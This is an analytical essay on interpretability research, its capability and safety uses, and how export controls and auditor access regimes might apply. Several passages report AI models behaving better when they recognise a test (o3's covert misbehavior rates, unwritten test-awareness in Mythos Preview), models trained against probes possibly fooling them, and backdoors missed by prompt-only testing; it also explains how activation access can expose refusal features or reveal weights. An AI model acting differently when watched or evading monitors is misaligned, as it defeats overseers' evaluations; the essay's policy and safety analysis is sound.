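The best-known claim of a capability gain involves the induction head, a mechanism that language models develop during training. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), an induction head predicts that B will follow A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, after "Harry Potter" appears once in a text, the model will predict "Potter" the next time it reaches "Harry".

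The mechanism takes two layers of attention, the operation by which a model uses information from earlier words. In the first, the position of "Potter" receives a record of the word before it. In the second, the new "Harry" is matched to that record, which directs attention to "Potter". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that abilities like this explain most of what transformers (the attention-based models behind most chatbots) learn from examples in a prompt.

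Attention is expensive because the model compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the new word, $x_i$ is the updated summary, and $A$ and $B$ are matrices set in training. In 2022, these models needed less compute on long texts but predicted language less well.

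*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction-head task, the model reads 30 symbols and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must answer 2. Two existing state-space designs did poorly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs could not reliably remember what followed a given symbol or compare symbols across a sequence.

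They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. H3 has a short memory for the last few symbols and a long memory for the whole sequence, with multiplications acting as gates. In the example, the 2 enters the long memory because the symbol before it was "a", and it comes out when "a" appears again.

Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

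| Design | Score on the toy induction task | Perplexity without attention layers | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | Not applicable | 20.6, with attention in every layer |

H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points when neither model had attention layers, but by only 0.2 when each had two. Attention directly supplies the recall that state space layers lack, so a designer who had never heard of induction heads could have got nearly the same result by combining the two kinds of layer.

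Other facts reduce the share of credit due to interpretability. Associative recall was a familiar test in machine learning before anyone described induction heads, and H3's multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier technique. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a 2025 survey, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap between state-space models and attention, but adds that a more flexible approach replaced its fixed construction a year later.

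That approach was *Mamba* (2023), in which the model selects what to keep in memory based on its input. The paper again used the induction-head task, which it credited to interpretability research. A small model trained on sequences of 256 symbols solved the task perfectly on sequences of up to about a million.

Researchers have kept using these tests since H3. *MDN* (2026) evaluates a new architecture on a harder version of associative recall, which it calls "highly predictive of language modeling performance". *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) also studies recall. Interpretability helped to supply the equivalent of a rocket test stand rather than an engine, because the tests let designers see where a low-compute architecture failed before they paid to train a large one.

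In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models". Potts was defending the field against the charge that it hadn't improved anything, so he had a reason to be generous. The claim is fair for H3, because Fu and colleagues say the two tasks motivated their design. But the evidence suggests that interpretability sped up a line of research that would probably have reached similar results without it.

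### Ten attention heads worth keeping

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) give a newer and clearer example in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They switched off attention heads in a trained transformer to see which ones it needed to look up information in its prompt. They kept those heads and trained more efficient state-space components to imitate the rest.

A hybrid that kept 2% of the attention heads, or ten in a model with a billion weights, recovered more than 95% of the original model's performance on tasks that depend heavily on retrieval. Earlier hybrids kept at least 25% of the heads. The new hybrid was also five to six times as memory-efficient as comparable ones.

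The design depended on the diagnosis here, because the researchers had to know which ten heads to keep. It saved computing resources without making the model more capable, and a billion weights is small by current standards. But a company that can't buy enough advanced chips would value those savings, and American chip controls are meant to limit what such companies can do.

Interpretability has also shown early signs of improving training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports "initial success" in using a model's attention patterns and activations to decide what to reward when teaching it to reason, but describes turning such findings into better training algorithms as the main challenge.

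### Repairing faults with the same methods

Some of the same techniques have helped researchers correct models. PISCES, a method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues published in 2025, removes a chosen concept from a model. As Barez and colleagues explain it, the researcher first finds the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that respond to the concept, such as biological toxins, and then finds the vectors in the model's weights that strongly activate those entries. The researcher rebuilds each vector with the unwanted entries made negative and puts it back.

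The edited models scored close to chance on questions about the removed concept and kept their general abilities. PISCES also did less damage to other knowledge than the methods it was compared with. Such editing is useful because ordinary safety training often only suppresses knowledge, which later training can bring back. But Barez and colleagues warn that some prompts may still retrieve some of the knowledge PISCES was supposed to erase, without any sign that the method has failed.

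*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Language models develop internal features related to whether a statement is true. The researchers trained simple probes to read these features and used the readings as rewards in further training, so the model learned to avoid statements that its activations indicated were doubtful. Press coverage reported a 58% reduction in hallucinations.

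*Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own work, reports no unwanted side effects and says the probe still worked as a monitor after training. The second finding matters because a model trained against a probe could learn to fool it instead of telling the truth. Goodfire has an interest in the result because it promotes interpretability as a way to guide training.

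Writing in August 2025, before this experiment, Potts was much less favorable about safety than about capabilities, and he could not point to a clear safety success. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered users extremely. OpenAI's staff found the problem by observing the model's behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look at its activations.

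Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards. The evidence for dual use is therefore good, but the documented effects on both sides are modest. They also overlap, since a model that makes fewer false statements is both safer and a better product.

### Publish, withhold or share selectively

In 2023, after H3 appeared, some AI safety researchers proposed deciding case by case how widely to share interpretability results. They argued that nobody can take back a published idea, and that most people who read machine-learning papers want to build stronger models rather than work on safety. A few findings also matter far more than the rest, so a series of harmless papers doesn't guarantee that the next one will be harmless.

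Under this proposal, researchers would show a risky result to a few trusted colleagues first and publish ordinary results widely. A basic insight into how networks compute would need the most caution, because it could suggest a new architecture. Probes would need less caution, and another example of a known type of circuit would need almost none.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a stricter position in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports the research, but thinks people should keep findings closed if they could significantly advance AI capabilities. They could share these findings within a network of researchers from several organizations, all committed to not using them to build stronger models. He accepts that this would slow the research.

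Soares could still be right. Interpretability may have produced few capability gains so far because it doesn't yet explain very much. The danger could grow as the field advances, since researchers who understand a model well enough to guarantee its safety may also understand it well enough to design a much better one.

Barez and colleagues defend open research. They accept that interpretability helps attackers as well as defenders, but they think this calls for responsible deployment, not restrictions on the research. Publication lets other people check results, repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise be missed.

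Their survey contains an example. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a type of abstract arithmetic. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account. If the first team had kept its work private, it might still believe its explanation. A similar error in a safety test could be dangerous, because a developer might release a model based on it.

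The two sides partly agree. Barez and colleagues also advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior when the potential harm is too great, and to contact developers before revealing a weakness in a deployed model. But they worry mainly about attacks on particular models, whereas Soares worries about general insights that speed up the whole field.

For general methods, the case for openness is currently stronger. Independent checks have corrected mistakes, and the capability gains that can be traced to published interpretability work are small, though companies don't usually reveal which internal findings shaped their models. A single major discovery could change this judgment. Soares does not propose government licensing, and there is no known detailed case for it.

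### A trial list entry

The following hypothetical entry, written in the style of the MTCR's Annex, shows what licensing would involve. No government has proposed it. The E in its number stands for technology, as in the Annex.

> 99.E.1. "Technology" "required" for the "development" of methods having all of the following:
>
> a. Usable for locating the internal components of a "large model" that produce a specified behavior;
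>
> b. Capable of accounting for 80% or more of that behavior; and
>
> c. Usable for changing that behavior without retraining the "large model".
>
> Technical note: A "large model" is one whose training used $10^{26}$ or more operations.

The three conditions are meant to pick out powerful methods that can both diagnose and modify an advanced model. The usual exemptions for published information and basic research would apply.

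### No agreed equivalent of range and payload

The 80% figure does the job that 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms do for missiles. It is based on faithfulness, a common score for circuits. One way to calculate it is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m_M - m_0}$$

where $m_M$ is the whole model's score on a task, $m_C$ is its score when only the circuit is working normally, and $m_0$ is its score when nothing is.

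The result depends on how the researcher switches off the other components. In an invented example, the whole model scores 0.90. If the researcher sets the other activations to zero, the circuit scores 0.58 and the baseline is 0.10, so $F = 0.48/0.80 = 60\%$. If the researcher sets them to their average values instead, the circuit scores 0.76 and the baseline is 0.20, so $F = 0.56/0.70 = 80\%$. The same circuit could therefore fall on either side of the threshold.

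Officials could fix this problem by specifying one procedure, much as the MTCR specifies full fuel tanks and the best trajectory. Deciding which behavior to test would be harder. A method might explain 90% of how a model matches verbs to subjects but 30% of how it plans a program. If the best score counted, nearly every method would qualify on some simple behavior. If the average counted, officials would need an agreed set of behaviors and models, but Barez and colleagues report that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks.

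Other methods use different scores, which can't easily be converted into one another.

| Method | Typical score | Problem with using it as a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well it separates two groups of activations | An easy concept gives a high score |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction error, and how few entries it uses | Using more entries reduces the error |
| Automatic description of features | How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | Depends on how the researcher sets up the scoring |
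| Circuit discovery | Faithfulness, coverage and computing cost | Depends on the behavior and on how other parts are switched off |

Sparse autoencoders trade off error against the number of entries, much as rockets trade off range against payload, so officials could similarly measure the error at a fixed number of entries. But a low error would not prove that the autoencoder had captured how the model works. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes hidden problems in these autoencoders, including entries that respond to several concepts and entries that duplicate each other. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores for automatic descriptions to choices about the scoring process.

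A threshold would also have missed the interpretability work behind H3. That work gave Fu and colleagues an idea about what language models need and a task with 30 symbols. Neither has a faithfulness score, so a control based on scores could let through the kind of basic insight that worries Soares most.

### What would a method be "required" for?

Technology controls normally depend on a controlled item, and no current list entry covers AI models. The trial entry instead defines the method it concerns, as the Wassenaar members did when they controlled technology for developing intrusion software without listing the software. "Required" would then mean information responsible for reaching the 80% score.

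Much of a typical methods paper would fail that test. Averaging activations or switching off a component is as general as a textbook chapter on combustion. A new trick that raised the score from 70% to 85% would pass. An exporter would have to separate the general methods from the trick within one paper, and might need to repeat the experiments without the trick to confirm that it caused the improvement.

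A government could instead put advanced models back on the list and ask whether a method was required for their performance. If the threshold were $10^{26}$ training operations, as in the withdrawn American entry, almost no interpretability method would count as required, because these methods aren't responsible for how much computation a developer uses.

A threshold based on what the model can do, such as its score on a test of hacking skills, would make more sense. Most general methods would still not qualify for listing. Bick and colleagues' technique of switching off attention heads works on almost any transformer and isn't specific to the controlled performance. Their list of ten heads is closer to the drawing of an injector that takes an engine past its threshold, but it applies to only one model.

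Different wording wouldn't solve the problem. A control on techniques "usable for" large models would cover techniques that researchers apply to models of every size. A control on techniques "specially designed for" large models would cover very little, since researchers often develop methods on small open models and then apply them to bigger ones.

### Posted online, or sent to six colleagues?

The American exemptions for published information and for research meant for publication would exclude most of what the entry would otherwise cover, leaving mainly methods that companies keep secret and results that researchers withhold.

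Exempting published methods from export controls would discourage selective publication. Suppose a researcher in Boston discovers a method that she thinks could speed up AI development. She can post it online without a license. But if she follows Soares's advice and sends it only to six trusted colleagues, one of them in London, she is exporting technology she doesn't intend to publish and may need a license. The law would burden the more careful choice, as the 2013 controls on intrusion software burdened people who reported security flaws privately.

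A license exception for close allies would help, but a trusted network might also include a Chinese or Indian researcher, whom the exception would not cover. Removing the exemption for published methods would also close the gap, by controlling those methods too. The United States tried something similar with encryption source code in the 1990s, and copies spread abroad anyway.

### Would the entry catch safety researchers?

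Safety researchers would be among the people most affected. They want to locate the components behind a harmful behavior and change them, which is almost exactly what the entry describes. PISCES would meet the entry's first and third conditions if it worked on a large enough model. If it also met the 80% condition, it would be uncontrolled only because its developers published it.

An AI company's interpretability team would have more trouble because it often works on unpublished methods and may have foreign members. Explaining a new technique at a team meeting could therefore be a deemed export. The same rule would apply to a team that used the technique only to improve the company's products, because the entry doesn't distinguish between purposes.

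The 2017 exemption for reporting software flaws would be a natural model for a similar exemption here, but it suits a flaw in one product better than a general method. The researcher in the earlier example could send her report to the router's manufacturer, while someone with a method for locating behaviors in any transformer has no single manufacturer to notify. Even if the flaw is in one open-weight model, thousands of people may be running their own copies, and it isn't clear which of them is responsible for fixing it.

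Officials could exempt all "safety research", but they would have to decide whether work like that of Prasad and colleagues qualifies. Companies have commercial reasons to reduce hallucinations, and an exporter could describe many performance improvements as safety work.

### Who already publishes interpretability research

Researchers commonly release their code, though no count of the field's public code is known. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* released its evaluation code, detailed results and trained autoencoders, and stated that these had "no demonstrated dual-use risk". Huang and colleagues maintain a public list of research on a code-sharing site and promise to update it.

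Many AI papers include a standard checklist in which researchers must describe their safeguards if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) all answer that this item doesn't apply. Three papers can't represent a field, and the item doesn't cover whether a method could help someone build a stronger model. But the answers suggest that some researchers see little reason to hold their work back.

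Much of this research comes from outside the United States. Bereska and Gavves work in Amsterdam, and the contact addresses in Huang and colleagues' survey include Fudan University in Shanghai and the University of Hong Kong. More than half of the institutions that Barez and colleagues list are outside the United States, in countries including Britain, Canada, Germany, Israel and Switzerland. Sharkey and colleagues include researchers at King's College London and Imperial College London.

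An American license requirement would not stop researchers in Shanghai or Amsterdam from developing and publishing similar methods, but it could make it harder for Americans to work with them on unpublished ideas. A control shared among many governments would cover more researchers, but those governments would first have to agree on a threshold that researchers have not found.

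## Tools tied to a particular model: could they be controlled?

Officials could control a tool that works on only one model by giving it the same status as the model, much as the MTCR puts a test rig made for a missile's guidance set in the same category as the guidance set. They would not need an agreed score for interpretability methods to do this. Whether this rule would prevent any harm depends on what someone who has the tool but not the model's weights can do.

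### How researchers fit a tool to one model

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made dictionaries of features for Gemma 3, a family of five open-weight Google models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. They ran text through each model, recorded its activations at three points in every layer, and trained sparse autoencoders on the recordings. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and one million entries. The five models have about 44 billion weights in total, but according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the project, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved training more than a trillion weights for the tools and storing about 110 petabytes of data.

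A dictionary entry is a direction in one model's activations, written as a list of numbers. The meaning of each position in the list depends partly on the random numbers the model's training started from, so a second model of the same design would represent the same concept with a different list. Someone who has the dictionary but not the model has no activations to apply it to. They can still read any labels researchers have given the entries, and they can count the numbers in an entry to find the model's width (the length of its activation vectors).

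To map circuits, researchers often train a related tool called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input. Researchers can link transcoders across layers to form a readable approximation of the model, which they use to produce a circuit graph. Each graph describes one model's response to one prompt, so it is little help with other models.

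A complete set of transcoders is more sensitive than a dictionary because it approximates a large part of the model's computation. It can't replace the model by itself because it lacks the attention layers, which carry information between words. But if the model were controlled, officials would have reason to treat its transcoders as rough copies of its parts rather than as test equipment.

A monitoring probe is much smaller. A company can run one alongside a deployed model to flag dangerous requests or signs of deception. An outsider who stole the probe could not calculate its score for any prompt without the model, because the score depends on the model's activations.

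An interface can give outsiders access to a model's internals without transferring the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents one for open-weight models, including a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. A researcher writes an experiment, and the NNsight software turns it into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, a remote computing service. NDIF runs the model, carries out the operations and returns the values the researcher asked to save. The software works with many models, but the remote connection is useful only while somebody hosts a model.

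Tools can sometimes transfer between closely related models. McDougall and colleagues made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by further training the ones for the original versions, because earlier work had found that most entries carry over. If a company builds a secret model from a public one, a dictionary for the public model may therefore partly work on the secret model.

### From chat replies to full weights

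The table lists levels of access to a model from shallowest to deepest, starting with chat replies and ending with a complete copy. The last column is a judgment, because no known official guidance covers the middle levels.

| Access | What the recipient learns about the model | Closer to using a service or receiving technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | How it responds to chosen prompts | Service |
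| Output probabilities | How likely it considered each possible next word, and possibly its width | Mostly service |
| Activations | What information it represents at each layer, and possibly some of its weights | In between; depends on which activations |
| Editing activations | Which internal features cause a behavior, including refusals | Service, though the findings may be sensitive |
| Full weights | Everything needed to run, copy and change it, given the architecture | Technology |

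A model's output probabilities can reveal its width, which is the number of values in its activation vector. In its last step, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. Suppose the vector has two values and the vocabulary has 1,000 words. Whatever prompts an outsider tries, each list of 1,000 scores will be a mixture of the same two lists, so the outsider can work out that the width is two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) warns that outside evaluators could use probabilities to uncover such details of a company's design.

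Activations can reveal the weights themselves. Many steps inside a model multiply an input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get an output $y = Wx$. Suppose an outsider records $n$ independent inputs, each with $n$ numbers, as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the matching outputs as the columns of $Y$. Then

$$W = YX^{-1}$$

For a model with a width of a few thousand, several pages of text would supply enough inputs in principle, though rounding errors would mean more are needed in practice. The calculation fails if the developer shares only the vector at the end of each layer, because several more complicated steps lie between the end of one layer and the end of the next. A license for "activations" would therefore have to specify which activations it covers.

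An outsider who can edit a model's activations can find out which features cause a behavior, such as a refusal. This may show them how to weaken the model's safeguards, even though the model stays on the developer's computers.

Receiving the weights is the clearest case. Harvard Law Review's essay on the Anthropic dispute accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. That would include access by a foreign employee who works directly with the weights.

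Evaluators' labels would cause trouble in a license. Charnock and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean that an evaluator can view and change a model's internal states, possibly through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense think tank RUSI, includes the weights themselves in white-box access. A license that used the term without defining it could permit either a supervised session or a complete copy of the weights.

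### How much data the activations take up

Google's Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, allows a rough estimate. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that the model has 42 layers and that a dictionary for one layer has 131,072 entries, 36.6 times the model's width. The width is therefore about 3,580. If a researcher records one vector per layer and stores each number in two bytes, each token (a word or piece of a word) produces

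$$42 \times 3{,}580 \times 2 \approx 300{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

At two bytes each, the weights take up about 18 gigabytes. The recordings reach that size after 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, the length of a short novel.

The tools vary just as widely in size. A fitted probe for one layer takes up about 7 kilobytes. A dictionary for one layer takes up about 1.9 gigabytes across two matrices, one for finding the active entries and one for rebuilding the vector. Dictionaries for all 42 layers would be more than four times the size of the model.

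A developer could therefore limit how much data an auditor takes away. A few megabytes in total would be enough for test scores and probes but far too little for the weights. The auditor also couldn't take away enough activations to train a dictionary, and would have to train it on the developer's computers and leave it there. Such limits protect large models better than small ones. At one gigabyte a day, a thief could copy Gemma 2 9B in 18 days, but a model with a trillion weights would take more than five years. A size limit would not stop an auditor from taking away a short description of how to get past a safeguard.

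### Giving the tool its model's status

A control list entry could cover software "specially designed" to examine or change the internals of a controlled model. Dictionaries fitted to that model would meet even the MTCR's strict definition of "specially designed", since they have no other use. General software for training dictionaries or recording activations would not qualify, because it works on many models.

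Under current American rules, the entry would cover nothing, because model weights are no longer on the control list.

Suppose a government again listed advanced models but exempted published weights, as the United States did in 2025. If each tool took its model's status, tools for open-weight models would remain free of controls, even if their makers kept them secret. This would exempt much of what researchers use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists published transcoders for Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. The tools' copyright licenses don't follow those of the models. Google applies its own terms of use to Gemma 3 but offers the tools under a Creative Commons license that allows reuse with credit. Export status wouldn't follow the model automatically either, so officials would have to state that rule explicitly.

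The rule should also cover what happens when that status changes. If a company published the weights of a controlled model, its unpublished dictionaries should be released from control the same day, since anyone could then train their own. The opposite change is harder. A developer might train a public model further until it crosses the control threshold. A public dictionary made for the original could still help someone study the new model, but the entry would not cover it because nobody designed it for the new model. Officials could write "usable for" instead, but they would then be trying to control a file that people around the world already have.

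Even a well-drafted rule would add little protection while the model's weights stayed secure, because a foreign laboratory could do little with the dictionary alone. If the laboratory had also stolen the weights, the dictionary would save it the expense of making one, but the theft of the weights would matter much more. The rule would help most with transcoders, which imitate parts of the model, and with detailed accounts of how the model's refusals work, which could help an attacker who can only chat with the model.

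### Segregated areas for auditors and foreign staff

A technology safeguards agreement allows a foreign spaceport to host an American rocket but bars the spaceport's staff from examining it. AI developers could let outside auditors work with a model on similar terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, accounts that expire automatically, escorts, background checks and on-site rooms for reading documents. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, has raised the possibility of auditing models in a "secure room (SCIF)", the kind of room governments use for classified material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but are kept out of their organization's competitive decisions.

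Monitors are a bigger problem in an audit than at a launch site, however, because auditors have secrets too. A monitor who watches the auditor work may see the test questions, and a developer that learns them can train the model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) found that current and proposed arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

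Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's weights and the auditor's test. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and can prove which program it ran. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test. Both approve the program, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed on.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested interpretability software in enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. An open-source program from the British government's AI Security Institute copied the model's activations. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on what data could leave the enclave.

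The enclave slowed this work by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% in ordinary use. The recording program makes the main processor send the graphics chips one instruction at a time, and the enclave must encrypt each exchange. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost speed. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves, so it has an interest in a favorable result. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial could not test whether a company would trust the arrangement with a secret model.

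Google DeepMind has let outsiders test a secret model inside enclaves, but with shallower access. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an auditing institute, and by Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined, which makes PySyft, does not mention access to activations. No known trial has combined a secret model with the deeper access that Pour Demain tested.

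Foreign employees are harder to supervise than auditors. A company could let a Canadian researcher run experiments through an interface while only American colleagues handled the weights. But interpretability staff use enormous amounts of activation data and write new code every day, and no monitor could check all of it. Roth's plan to keep one student away from the controlled data failed under much easier conditions. Spaceport restrictions also last for only one launch campaign, while a research job lasts for years. Automatic limits on what leaves the system would be more practical than escorts, and a company could apply them to everyone, since an American employee can also steal weights.

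### What outside evaluators have received

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave unusually broad access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies could remove their own confidential information from the public report but had no right to approve the report as a whole. Any of them could also have withdrawn before approving its information for publication, without METR telling the public.

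The British institute, UK AISI, says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

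That access depends on the company's consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its newest model to the institute, and that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of advanced AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cautions that this may have been an isolated decision, since the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An export license requirement would let the American government block such tests even when a company wanted them.

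These accounts do not mention outsiders recording or editing activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs.

### Leaks and missed faults

The best argument for limits is that some recipients have failed to keep models secret. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, cite the leak as a case of accidental exposure. They also warn that thieves can steal an evaluator's password or use an account the developer forgot to close. They acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

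Evaluators sometimes receive a version of a model without its usual refusals, which a dishonest evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. American officials worried about a similar transfer of knowledge in the Long March review, where Chinese engineers saw how experienced outsiders investigated a failure.

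But evaluators who see only replies can miss serious faults. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that ordinary testing misses. A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

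Those passages appeared in o3's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. Using probes and a tool that describes activations in words, Anthropic found unwritten signs of such recognition in 6.5% of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% in which the model wrote it down. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to see activations and steer the model on the same terms as a company's own staff. Apollo would benefit from such access, but these results are good evidence that evaluators need more than chat replies.

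Licensing could also take up time that evaluators don't have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If officials took a month to approve a license, the company might release the model before the evaluation began.

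The LLaMA leak is strong evidence against handing out weights, but only weak evidence against letting auditors study activations on the developer's computers. A government that controlled weights could reasonably require a license to transfer weights or a full set of transcoders, and give standing permission for audits in approved facilities. It would also need to decide who supervises those audits. At Alcântara, the American government decides who may enter the restricted areas. AI developers now choose their own auditors and set the terms of access, so a developer that also supplied the supervisors would control nearly every part of its own audit.

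## Capability evaluations: what existing controls already reach

Most capability evaluations involve only sending prompts and reading replies, without access to a model's weights or activations, so a control on interpretability tools would not affect them. But evaluators testing whether a model can help build a weapon ask it about weapons, and sometimes it answers correctly. American rules already cover much unpublished information about making weapons, so parts of these evaluations may need a license even without a new entry on a control list.

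### When a model's answer is technical data

ITAR controls "technical data" about military items, which according to eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* includes information required to design, produce, test or repair them. The definition applies regardless of who wrote the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore argues that a chatbot's reply can be technical data just as a photocopied blueprint can, and that the same applies to "technology" under the EAR.

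The Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy group, tested whether this happens in practice. It worked with a specialist who had analyzed for the State Department which items count as military. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military item. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. They didn't try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user might obtain more.

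The institute presents this as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check the answers, and the answers' legal status rests on expert opinion rather than a State Department ruling. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid guiding people who want such information, so nobody else can repeat the test.

ITAR excludes public domain information and the general principles that schools and universities teach, which exempts much of what a model can explain about rockets. Just Security argues that the exclusion has limits, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains, and a private reply to one user is not publication. The first point is hard to apply, because officials would have to decide when a combination of public facts becomes new information.

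Someone must also be responsible for the export. The person who asked the question is the recipient, so the most likely exporter is the company that runs the model and decides who can use it. Civil penalties don't require intent, and a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model.

Licensing works best when an exporter can examine a document and identify the recipient before sending anything. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes a similar point about models that anyone can call at any time. An AI company doesn't know what its model will write, and users can lie about their location and nationality. Classifying a single answer can take an expert hours. If users asked 10,000 engineering questions a day that might involve controlled information, and each answer took two hours to classify, the company would need 2,500 experts working eight-hour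 days. Refusing all such questions would avoid the problem but make the model useless for much ordinary engineering.

The argument about outputs avoids one weakness of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which treated access to a model as a release of the model. A Harvard Law Review essay discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that each answer might be "technology" in its own right. The user plainly receives the answer, so nobody has to show that the model was released. The essay objects that answers a model hasn't yet written are only potential information. That objection doesn't help evaluators much, because they deliberately draw out dangerous answers, record them and show them to colleagues.

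China has proposed a different approach to remote use. In October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says that installing a restricted model abroad would count as exporting its technology, but letting foreigners use it through an app or programming interface would not. The spokesperson was discussing the model and did not address whether a particular reply could contain controlled information.

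### Biosecurity tests with foreign specialists

Evaluators who test a model's biological capabilities ask it short questions about weapons, hold long conversations with it and give it multi-step tasks. They also record how easily they get past its safeguards. Many of the best specialists are foreign, and under the deemed export rule, showing them controlled information counts as an export even in an American office.

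Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) write in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that permission can take a month or more, while companies often finish their tests within weeks. A company can therefore delay its model, run a worse test using only US citizens, or go ahead and risk breaking the law.

To find out whether it needs permission, a company first checks whether the information is already public, which its confidential test results usually aren't. It then has to work out which regulations apply. The EAR cover unpublished information about producing listed pathogens and toxins, and the ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. The table shows the usual result for three people who read the same unpublished answer in San Francisco.

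| Citizenship of the reader | If the EAR apply | If ITAR applies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No license | No license |
| Canada | Often no license | State Department authorization |
| China | License, unless an exception applies | Authorization, which officials normally refuse |

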